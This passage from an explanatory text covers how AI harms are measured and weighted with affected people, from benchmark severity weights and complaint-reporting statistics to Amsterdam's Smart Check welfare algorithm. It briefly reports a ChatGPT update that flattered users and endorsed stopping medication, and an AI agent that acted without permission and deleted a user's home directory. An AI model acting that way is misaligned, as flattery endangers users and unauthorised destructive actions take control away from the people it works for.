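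These results are indirect evidence about severity, because participants said how far they agreed that a reply was toxic, not how much harm it would do. All the prompts were about gender, so the gap between men and women might be smaller on other topics. But the study suggests that recruiting a few members of each group won't capture the range of opinion within that group.

### Combining weights when people disagree

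Suppose 100 claimants consider tools A and B. Seventy-five give a home visit a weight of 0.1. The other 25 have fled persecution or a violent partner and are terrified of strangers at the door, so they give it 0.9. The office could combine their answers in several ways.

| Rule | Weight of a visit | Tool A | Tool B | Safer tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 | A |
| Average | 0.3 | 5.0 | 4.9 | B |
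| Separate scores: larger group | 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 | A |
| Separate scores: smaller group | 0.9 | 11.0 | 6.7 | B |
| Worst-group score | Each group's own | 11.0 | 6.7 | B |

A majority vote discards the 25 people's answers, so the result would be the same if they had chosen 0.2 or if there had been 49 of them.

The average takes them into account, but it hides the split, since nobody thinks the right weight is 0.3. It also depends on who takes part. If 20 of the 100 claimants had fled danger instead of 25, the average would be 0.26 and A would win.

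Separate scores show the disagreement if the office picks groups whose opinions differ. If it published one score for men and one for women, and each group contained the same mixture of opinions, the two scores would match and hide the disagreement. The office would still have to choose between the tools, but separate scores can help it find a better option than either, which an average of 0.3 would not reveal. For example, it could choose A and let anyone who fears a visit come to the office instead.

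The worst-group rule compares the tools by their scores for whichever group fares worst. It protects a small group that others would outvote, but the group's size doesn't affect the result, which would be the same if only one claimant in a thousand dreaded visits. The rule also rewards exaggeration, because a group can control the decision by claiming a high enough weight.

Averages and worst-group scores also depend on which harm is given a weight of 1. In the table, everyone gives a stopped payment a weight of 1, which assumes that it is equally bad for both groups. Suppose the office gives a visit a weight of 1 instead. The larger group now gives a stopped payment a weight of 10, and the smaller group gives it about 1.1. For the larger group, A scores 30 and B scores 43. For the smaller group, A scores 12.2 and B scores 7.4. The larger group now fares worst, and both the worst-group rule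 and the average favor A, although neither group has changed its views. Health researchers partly avoid this problem by measuring every condition against death, which gives everyone the same fixed point. A welfare office would need its own reference, such as losing one's home.

Rankings don't need a common unit, but combining them by majority can produce a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank a stopped payment, a home visit and a threatening letter from worst to least bad. The first group ranks them payment, visit, letter; the second, visit, letter, payment; and the third, letter, payment, visit. Two-thirds of people then think the stopped payment is worse than the visit, two-thirds think the visit is worse than the letter, and two-thirds think the letter is worse than the stopped payment.

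The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options cannot always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous opinions and rank each pair by people's views of that pair alone, unless it simply follows one person. In a 2024 paper listed in Social Foundations of Computation's *Publications*, Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to AI benchmarks that combine rankings from many tasks, treating the models as candidates and the tasks as voters.

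Ali and colleagues tested how different rules for combining the toxicity ratings affect training. They trained seven small models using five such rules and compared each result with the untrained model.

| How they handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

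Majority voting did little better than using only one rater's answer. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of that advantage could come from more training examples, but averaging gives only one label per reply and worked almost as well. This supports the idea that disagreement contains useful information. The comparison doesn't show which rule treats people most fairly, because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the results for toxicity by one standard.

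An office may not need to agree on a weight. It can publish the tipping point of 0.29 and ask people whether their own weight is above or below it. Two claimants who choose 0.5 and 0.9 weigh visits differently but agree that B is safer.

### A mental health benchmark with weights from experts

Yu and colleagues' small benchmark on teenagers' mental health shows how expert weights work. It tests how chatbots reply when an American teenager discloses a problem directly, hints at it, puts it into a role-play or reveals it gradually. The severity levels come from CANS-MH, an assessment for children with mental health difficulties, and run from 0 (no action needed) to 3 (immediate action needed). Yu and colleagues used expert judgment to convert the four levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

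A language model graded the replies on five skills that youth therapists need, such as building trust. Its grades matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 items. To estimate the potential harm from each chatbot, Yu and colleagues multiplied the number of conversations by the severity weight and by how far the replies fell short. The number of conversations is a rough estimate, based on a survey-based figure of 5.4 million American teenagers who have used generative AI for mental health advice and an assumption about how often they do so.

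For suicide attempts that caused an injury, the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol came to about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol gave worse replies. Both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimates assume that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. (The figures for Gemini don't add up: its 14,000 monthly conversations are nearly twice what its stated reach of 10% implies.)

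The severity weights matter more when someone compares different problems. Suppose one chatbot mishandles 30 conversations at level 1, and another mishandles five at level 3. With the experts' weights, the first chatbot scores 3 and the second scores 5. With equal steps between levels (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), they score 10 and 5, so the order reverses.

Experts are a reasonable source for some of this, since they know which signs tend to come before a suicide attempt. But the levels describe how urgently an adult should act, which isn't quite the same as how bad the experience is for the teenager. A humiliating reply to someone at level 1 might stop her from asking anyone for help again, but it would count only a tenth as much as a similar failure at level 3.

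The paper doesn't describe teenagers helping to choose the weights, write the scenarios or grade the replies, although Yu and colleagues recommend consulting affected communities. Researchers have good reason to be careful about questioning distressed teenagers. They could instead question young adults who went through similar problems, or show teenagers who are well some replies to milder problems and ask which reply would make them stop talking. The young adults may misremember how it felt, and the teenagers would partly be guessing, but either group could reveal a harm that the experts had underrated.

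### What happens when nobody sets the weights

Designers sometimes avoid the question of severity by counting every test equally. This still weights the harms, because a topic with more tests counts for more. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), publishes results under two sets of weights.

ImpactBench combines 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. 460 of the metrics check whether a chatbot does something helpful, such as encouraging a student to reason for herself, and 349 check whether it avoids something harmful, such as excessive flattery. One language model plays a teenager or an adult in a conversation of up to six turns, and another judges the chatbot's behavior. Across 48,540 conversations with ten models, the chatbots did the helpful thing 68.7% of the time but avoided the harmful thing only 53.1% of the time.

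The main results give every conversation equal weight. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every benchmark had equal weight. The order of the models on helpful behavior stayed the same, but their order on avoiding harm changed. These were the top four:

| Model | Harm avoided, equal weight per conversation | Harm avoided, equal weight per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
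| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B also swapped sixth and seventh place. These changes are small, and less than a percentage point separates second place from fourth when benchmarks count equally. But the two weighting methods are very different. One benchmark, based on a list of harms from Stanford, has 109 of the 349 harm metrics and accounts for 31% of the score if conversations count equally, but 4% if benchmarks do. Another benchmark has only one harm metric, which also gets 4% of the weight if benchmarks count equally.

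Neither method accounts for how bad the harms are. The list of harmful behaviors includes both calling the user by a pet name and encouraging her to withdraw from other people. Few people would call these equally serious, but avoiding either counts equally in a chatbot's favor. Severity weights could change the rankings much more than the choice between conversations and benchmarks did.

Leaving those weights to experts wouldn't remove disagreement. Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and for four of the metrics, four or five experts reviewed the same conversations. Pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the metric. They were judging only whether the behavior had occurred, which should be easier than judging how bad it was.

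Affected people can influence ImpactBench, but mostly indirectly. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that anyone with expertise can add metrics, even if they lack technical skills, and that users can flag results that don't match their experience. But submitters are asked to justify each metric with empirical citations, which a researcher can supply far more easily than a teenager who has become dependent on a chatbot. Because every metric adds to the weight of its topic, the people who submit the most metrics have the most influence on the overall score.

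The project also publishes the results for each metric and the transcripts behind them. A group of parents or former heavy users could therefore choose their own severity weights, recalculate the scores and see whether the ranking changes, without running any new conversations.

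## How often harm happens: counting people's own reports

Risk also depends on how often each harm happens. A benchmark's failure rate can't show this, because its prompts aren't a sample of real use. A model can fail a third of the questions about explosives even though hardly any users ask about them. It can also pass every question and still hurt people in a way the test doesn't cover.

### Adjusting a failure rate for real use

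The weighting by prevalence that Yu and colleagues propose is a partial correction:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The main table in the paper swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content, so those two rows don't follow from the formula. The refusal rates in the appendix give these results:

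| Category | Requests refused | Share of real requests | Answered requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model refuses violent and sexual requests at similar rates, but it answers nearly ten times as many sexual ones, mainly because users send far more of them. (The paper's main text repeats the mistake and gives the figure of 11,500 to violence.)

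The adjustment can change which model looks safer. According to the same appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% of prompts across these four categories, and Meta's Llama 3 8B refused 83%. But Opus refused sexual content, the most common category, less often than Llama did, so it would answer about 20,000 such requests in every million queries, compared with about 13,700 for Llama.

Exposure is different from harm, since an adult who asks for an erotic story and gets one may be happy with it, while a single answer about explosives could lead to deaths. The formula also counts every refusal as safe, although a curt refusal could hurt someone who asks about self-harm. And it relies on the model refusing real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and offer the figures only as an illustration.

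One attempt to get closer to actual losses puts the cost of copyright failures at roughly $10,000 a year for a platform with 1,000 daily users. The estimate multiplies GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate (0.6%) by the share of queries that try to trick the model (about 1%), the chance that a complaint reaches court (about 0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.65 million) and a typical award ($31,591). This covers the platform's legal costs but doesn't measure artists' losses. The 0.2% comes from dividing 3,944 federal lawsuits a year by about two million takedown notices, so the total excludes artists who complain but can't afford to sue.

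Even a company with complete chat logs would have this problem. Somebody has to hear from the people who used the chatbot because, as Dai points out, usage data can't show why they used it or what happened to them afterward.

### Reporting systems

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which an administrator combines people's reports of bad experiences with an AI product, looks for patterns and acts on what it finds. The administrator could be the company that makes the product, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a charity. The company can fix a fault quickly, but it can hide the results. A charity can publish them or go to court, but it knows little about the product beyond what people report, and its funding may run out.

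Combining the reports is essential. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to reply. A bank can settle one customer's complaint without anyone asking why a hundred others made the same one. By contrast, officials monitor the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, for side effects that people report unusually often. Dai and colleagues know of no public system like VAERS in mainstream use for AI. The best-known AI incident databases mostly collect news stories.

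Some smaller efforts have succeeded. The FairFare project gathered pay data from ride-hail drivers, which helped them organize and influenced legislation. In April 2025, ChatGPT users complained online that after an update it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas, such as stopping medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. But that fault affected all kinds of users and made for funny or alarming posts. Complaints about a fault that stops a few hundred people's benefits would probably not spread as widely.

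### Testing whether a group reports more than its share

Reports don't come with a denominator. Sixty complaints could come from 100 harmed people or from 10,000. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, get around this by comparing groups. If $\mu_G^0$ is group $G$'s share of everyone the system deals with, and $\mu_G$ is its share of the reports, the hypotheses are

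$$H_0: \mu_G \le \beta\,\mu_G^0 \qquad H_1: \mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0$$

Here $\beta$ is how much over-representation the administrator will tolerate. If $\beta$ is 1.5 and a group makes up 20% of loan applicants, the test checks for evidence that the group sends more than 30% of the reports.

The administrator will want to check after every report to catch a problem early. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because repeating it often enough will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the overall chance of a false alarm, however long they run. One version counts the group's reports and compares the count with a threshold that rises over time.

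Another works like a bet. The administrator starts with an imaginary dollar for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group. After each report, the administrator multiplies the money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(x - \beta\,\mu_G^0)$$

where $x$ is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the method adjusts as reports arrive.

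Suppose $\beta\mu_G^0$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ stays at 0.5. Each report from the group then multiplies the money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends 20% of the reports, the bet breaks even on average, since $0.2 \times 1.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1$. If the group sends 20% of the reports or fewer, the chance that the money ever reaches $290 is at most 1 in 290. An administrator who tests 29 groups can sound the alarm at $290 and keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%. If the group sends half of the reports, the money will typically reach $290 after about 50 reports.

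Dai and colleagues ran the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set $\beta$ at 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected. However, the researchers already knew, in hindsight, which side effect to look for. VAERS also receives reports that manufacturers and health professionals have to file, and an AI complaints system might have no such mandatory reports.

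### When the less harmed group complains more

An alarm shows that a group sends more than its share of reports. The group may not suffer more than its share of harm, because some groups may be more likely than others to report the harm they experience.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People harmed | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Harmed people who report | 5% | 20% |
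| Reports | 5 | 10 |

Group Y suffers half as much harm as group X but sends twice as many reports. Perhaps people in group X are afraid they will lose their benefits if they complain, or don't know they can. Fifteen reports are too few to trigger an alarm. But if reports kept arriving in these proportions, a test with $\beta$ at 1.2 would eventually flag group Y, and more reports would only strengthen the wrong impression.

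Dai and colleagues show that an administrator can conclude from an alarm that the group's relative risk, which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is at least $\beta/b$. Here $b$ is the number of reports per harmed person in the group, divided by the same figure for the whole population. In the example, 150 harmed people send 15 reports, or 0.1 each, while Group Y's 50 harmed people send 0.2 each, so $b$ is 2. Group Y sends 67% of the reports but makes up 50% of the population, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.33. Its relative risk is at least 1.33/2, or 0.67. This is also the true value, since Group Y's 5% rate of harm is two-thirds of the average rate of 7.5%.

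So the formula gives the right answer if the administrator knows that $b$ is 2. An administrator who assumes that everyone reports at the same rate will set $b$ to 1 and conclude that group Y suffers a third more harm than average. No one can tell from the reports alone which value is right.

A second formula allows for reports from people who weren't harmed. Suppose unharmed members of a group report at the population's average rate, and harmed members at twice that rate. If the group sends 1.5 times its share of reports, half of its members must have been harmed. The formula gives an actual rate of harm, but the administrator has to assume two reporting rates instead of one.

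Dai and colleagues used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large American lenders to examine the effect of reporting behavior. They counted a rejection as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. They had no real complaints, so they simulated three patterns: everyone turned down complains, people with healthier finances complain more, or people with worse finances complain more. With 115 groups and $\beta$ at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on the simulation. The groups it flagged had suffered about 65% to 70% more harm than average.

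This is encouraging, but the simulations leave out the problem in the table above. An applicant's chance of complaining depended only on their finances, not on their race, age or sex. If older applicants complained less than younger ones with the same finances, the test could do much worse.

### Correcting for people who don't report

The most reliable correction is a survey that asks a random sample of each group what happened to them and whether they reported it. If the survey found the reporting rates in the table, the office could divide each group's number of reports by its rate to estimate that 100 people were harmed in group X (5/0.05) and 50 in group Y (10/0.20).

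The survey would have to be very large to estimate those rates. Interviews with 200 people from group X would find about 20 who were harmed, only one of whom had reported it. Using the survey to measure harm directly would be easier. Interviews with 500 people from each group would usually be enough to show that group X is worse off. The office could still use the reports to decide which harms to ask about and when a survey is worth the cost.

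Outreach can help too, but it may raise reporting too much. If visits from a charity raised the reporting rate in group X to 20%, the group would send 20 reports to group Y's 10, which matches the true ratio of harm. If the visits raised it to 40%, group X would send 40 reports and seem to be harmed four times as often as group Y. Asking everyone the same question at the same point is safer. Dai and colleagues suggest offering people the chance to report after each use of a system. The office could put a short form in every decision letter, though some people would still be too frightened to fill it in.

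They also suggest checking a sample of the reports or paying for those that turn out to be accurate. Checking catches false reports but can't find missing ones. Payment may bring in more reports, but mostly from people who already know about the scheme and can prove what happened.

Statisticians have developed ways to estimate how readily residents report problems to city authorities. Several people may report the same fallen tree, and the time between their reports gives some idea of the reporting rate in that area. This would be hard to do for benefit payments, because usually only one household would report a stopped payment.

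### Harms found in Reddit posts

People already use social media to describe their experiences with AI, and two studies from 2026 tried to use Reddit posts to learn about harm.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) started with 5.7 million posts written on 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm or distress from AI. It then extracted the main concepts from each post, merged similar ones and organized them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers deliberately didn't give the model an existing list of harms.

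Their list of harms fully covered 13 of the 24 subcategories in the MIT Risk Repository, an expert list, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the centralization of power. It also included harms that the expert list lacked, such as the extra work that falls on staff when managers impose AI tools too early. About 8,500 posts described another of these harms, grief when a company withdraws a chatbot that someone has grown attached to. Posts about AI agents that act without permission rose steeply in early 2026. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

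The collection is less impressive than its size suggests. In a check of 100 posts, 15 of the 50 that the model had labeled as harm weren't about harm. One of the 50 it had rejected was, so Rowe and colleagues report that the model found 97% of the harm posts. But the full collection contains about nine times as many rejected posts as accepted ones. If one in 50 of those rejected posts was about harm, the model missed roughly 100,000 and found only about 80% of the harm posts. One post is very thin evidence for any such estimate. The largest category, with 45% of the posts, was user frustration, much of it routine complaints about usability.

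Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied a single forum in more depth, using 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic and tracked how common each topic was over time. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

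The researchers also applied a sequential test to the therapy posts as if the posts were arriving live. It raised an alert on 29 October 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's flattery became widely known. However, they had chosen the therapy topic by hand, with hindsight. When they used the topics the software had learned from the forum's first few months, the test never raised an alert.

A rise in such posts doesn't necessarily mean a rise in harm, because some describe benefits. Of the posts about therapy that didn't also mention companionship, 20% told a story about how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Post counts also depend on what people find worth posting. Posts about programming, for example, became rarer, probably because using ChatGPT to write code was no longer novel.

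The topics people complain about can differ widely from the topics they use a chatbot for. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users wrote 1,332 posts on the forum complaining about the change. At least 30.5% of those posts involved emotional support or attachment, compared with about 2% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI. Dai and colleagues see the gap as some evidence of how much this use matters to people. That seems right, but the gap doesn't show how many people were hurt, because upset users are much more likely to post.

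Both studies miss many of the people in the earlier examples. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues expect their list to underrepresent harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalized communities. Their filter also dropped posts that didn't explicitly mention an AI tool. If an algorithm stopped a claimant's payments and she wrote only that they had stopped and nobody would tell her why, her post would not appear in the data.

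### Is reading people's posts participation?

Neither research team even consulted the people who wrote the posts. Rowe and colleagues accept that posting in public isn't consent to research, and say their method can't replace participatory research. They removed identifying details and will release only summaries, which protects people's privacy.

Reddit users raise whatever matters to them, in their own words, before any researcher has decided what to ask, so they have more influence over which harms are listed than people who tick boxes in a survey. But the researchers, using software, decide what each post means.

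For example, a researcher could count the posts about losing GPT-4o as evidence that the chatbot made people dependent, or that OpenAI hurt people by taking it away. On the first reading, withdrawing the model reduces harm in the long run. One user whose post Rowe and colleagues paraphrase found it dismissive to call people who missed the old model delusional, and might well object to a measure that counted the attachment itself as the harm.

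The researchers could turn this kind of research into consultation by taking a draft list of harms back to the forums and asking whether it describes what people meant. For co-development, they would need a panel that includes people who don't use Reddit to agree on which harms to track and what should trigger an alert.

Formal reporting systems count more plausibly as participation, because people choose to send a report and know what it is for. But people can send hundreds of reports and still have no say in how the administrator uses them. The most important choice is $\beta$, which sets how much extra harm a group must bear before anyone investigates. In the mortgage simulation where people with healthier finances complained more, raising $\beta$ from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average wait for an alarm from about 640 reports to about 16,400. Choosing $\beta$ is a value judgment, so affected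 people should share in it. They would have more power if the administrator also promised in advance to suspend the system they were reporting on when the alarm sounded, because their reports could then force a response.

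## When the people consulted reject the system

An office that promises to suspend a tool when complaints reach a threshold assumes that the tool should run until then. Some of the people it consults may object to scoring welfare applicants for fraud at all, and adding a harm to the list or changing a weight doesn't address that. Amsterdam's welfare department heard this objection in 2022 and went ahead anyway. The case is unusually well documented because the department opened its files to journalists.

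### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be late during the investigation. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find real problems in a larger share of those cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. According to one of the resulting articles, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million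 a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine learning model that shows how each piece of information affects a prediction. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as her assets and number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the caseworkers' biases too. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes another weakness, which is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

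In autumn 2021, staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare. Its members, 15 at most, included benefit recipients and advocates. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had no objection to the project, but in March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

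The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved it, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that everyone on the council had opposed the pilot from the start.

### A bias that changed direction

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had to choose a definition of bias to judge whether the model was biased, and Lighthouse's figures for the first model show how much the answer depended on that definition.

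| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against people without Dutch citizenship on every row except the last, where it looks biased against Dutch citizens. As with demographic parity and equal opportunity, making the model fairer by one measure can make it less fair by another. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable and starts from the harm to applicants, but neither the city nor the journalists describe recipients helping to make it.

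By this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were wrongly flagged more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

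The city then reweighted the training data. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to past cases with a real problem and more weight to cases without one. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost eliminated the gap between the two groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was advising the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that this would be hard to detect.

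In the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications in spring and summer 2023. According to the journalists, it increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Lighthouse thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

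Some of that reversal may have been chance. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, a gap of 22%. With so few people, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike.

De Koning's team wanted another year of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. Caseworkers went back to doing the screening, although the city's own analysis had found them biased too. Van der Vliet said her council had always called the old process discriminatory.

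### The city's account and the journalists'

The city's own account, Open Research Amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in developing the algorithm. It reports the advice to stop and the reasons for it, and points to the variables the team removed. It also says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

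The journalists, however, found that the model did no better. Their articles differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse says the model had replaced the caseworkers, while the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside it. If the model had replaced them, nobody could have compared the two on the same applicants, which may be why the city and the journalists disagree.

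The city also overstates what the Participation Council achieved. Its members got some variables removed, but they had asked the city to stop, and the city stopped only after a pilot they had opposed. The city connects their advice to its decision to stop by noting that elected councillors later shared their concerns. That is true of the concern about discrimination, but it doesn't show that the advice caused the decision.

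Shorter official descriptions leave out the refusal. In an overview of participation projects, Open Research Amsterdam credits the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm. The official Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the system as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff. It mentions neither the advice to stop nor the reason the project ended.

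In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the council system wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. Under the rules for the council's successor, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city must expressly weigh the new council's advice but needn't follow it. Members of the old council can't join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes the members who had learned to question an algorithm.

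### What a measure made with recipients could have shown

The most likely gain concerns parents. The city never tested whether the model treated them differently. Lighthouse did, and found that among applicants with nothing to investigate, the first model was more likely to flag full-time parents than others. Reweighting by nationality widened the gap. The city could have found this in 2022, before it scored any real applicants. Van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, so she might have asked about single mothers. But the council's reported objections don't mention parents, so the question might not have come up.

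Recipients might also have asked the city to measure its caseworkers first. The council's members already thought the old process discriminated. A shared measure could have tested that claim in 2021, and the city might have tried to correct the caseworkers' bias before building a model to replace them.

The city's measure counted every wrongful investigation equally, whether an official asked for one more bank statement or turned up at the door. Recipients could have helped the city distinguish these cases and count late payments. They could also have turned their complaint about proportionality into a limit on how many people the city may investigate without cause for each real problem it finds. Under the old process that number was above one, since more than half of investigations found nothing.

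None of this would have revealed the poor threshold, which was a technical fault, or resolved the complaint about democratic control. The city could meet the council's objection to the age variable by changing the model. But neither a changed model nor a better score would have resolved the council's objection to running such an experiment on citizens.

### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena use the term "legibility trap" for the way agencies' records leave out demands not to use a system. They take the idea of legibility from the scholar James Scott, who described how states simplify society into categories that officials can administer. They think the trap works the same way however sincere the staff are, because an agency fixes the categories of its records before it consults anyone.

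The 22 documents date from 2014 to 2024 and include contracts, evaluations, ordinances and a few texts from community groups and news media. For each document, the two researchers noted whether affected people are quoted, paraphrased, represented by statistics or absent, which words describe their contribution, and where it appears. They also noted how officials justified the decision and which recorded demands the official text omits. Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled differences by discussion, but they did not report how often they had agreed.

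Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families reported to its hotline for suspected child maltreatment. The county's FAQ calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six meetings about the project. A process evaluation lists the people consulted, including staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, but no affected families. Some people object that the tool counts poverty as danger to children, but Pandey and Saxena found no official document that treats this objection as input. The county's ethics review concluded that it was hard to imagine an ethical argument against using "the most accurate predictive instrument".

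This is good evidence that the county counted professionals as the community. It is weaker evidence that the county's paperwork filtered out the objection about poverty, because advocacy groups attended and may have spoken for families. The method calls for a community-produced document in each case, but the list has none for Allegheny, so the objection comes from a study outside the list, published in 2019 by Anna Brown and colleagues. One of Brown's coauthors, Rhema Vaithianathan, was also the lead author of the report on developing the Allegheny tool. At least one of the tool's developers therefore knew of the objection by 2019, even if it never entered the official record.

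The county's defenders can also say that calls will keep coming without the tool, and somebody will still have to decide which families to investigate. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, summarize the usual defense that such models are more accurate and consistent than workers or checklists. But Pandey and Saxena cite an analysis in which the Allegheny algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in whose cases went forward, and workers reduced it to 9%. That undercuts the idea that the tool corrects staff bias. Even a perfectly accurate tool wouldn't address the objection of a mother who thinks the county should help poor families instead of scoring them.

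In 2017, without public input or a city council vote, Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition to use with Project Green Light, a camera surveillance program. After years of protest, the council voted in September 2020 to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, an organizer, told the meeting that the technology was "racially biased and being banned in predominately white cities". Councilmember James Tate answered that crime victims wanted every available tool. In Pandey and Saxena's view, this turned a charge of racist surveillance into one preference to weigh against another.

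It may have been, but both quotations come from a radio station's report, which can't show what the council's own minutes left out. Tate may also have understood Petty and disagreed, and losing a vote is different from going unheard. The 2017 contract is the clearer case of people going unheard, because residents had no vote. A 2021 ordinance now requires a hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police define themselves.

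Organizing against a surveillance center at the port led Oakland to create a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Before the city acquires surveillance technology, its council must consider the commission's recommendation and decide that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena say four features give residents some power: the law allows for a refusal before any particular consultation begins, the commission is independent of the police, the city must justify a purchase, and the police must report every year.

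The commission can still only make recommendations, and Pandey and Saxena give no example of a purchase it prevented. Its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to get information from city departments. In 2021 the nonprofit Secure Justice sued, claiming that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested.

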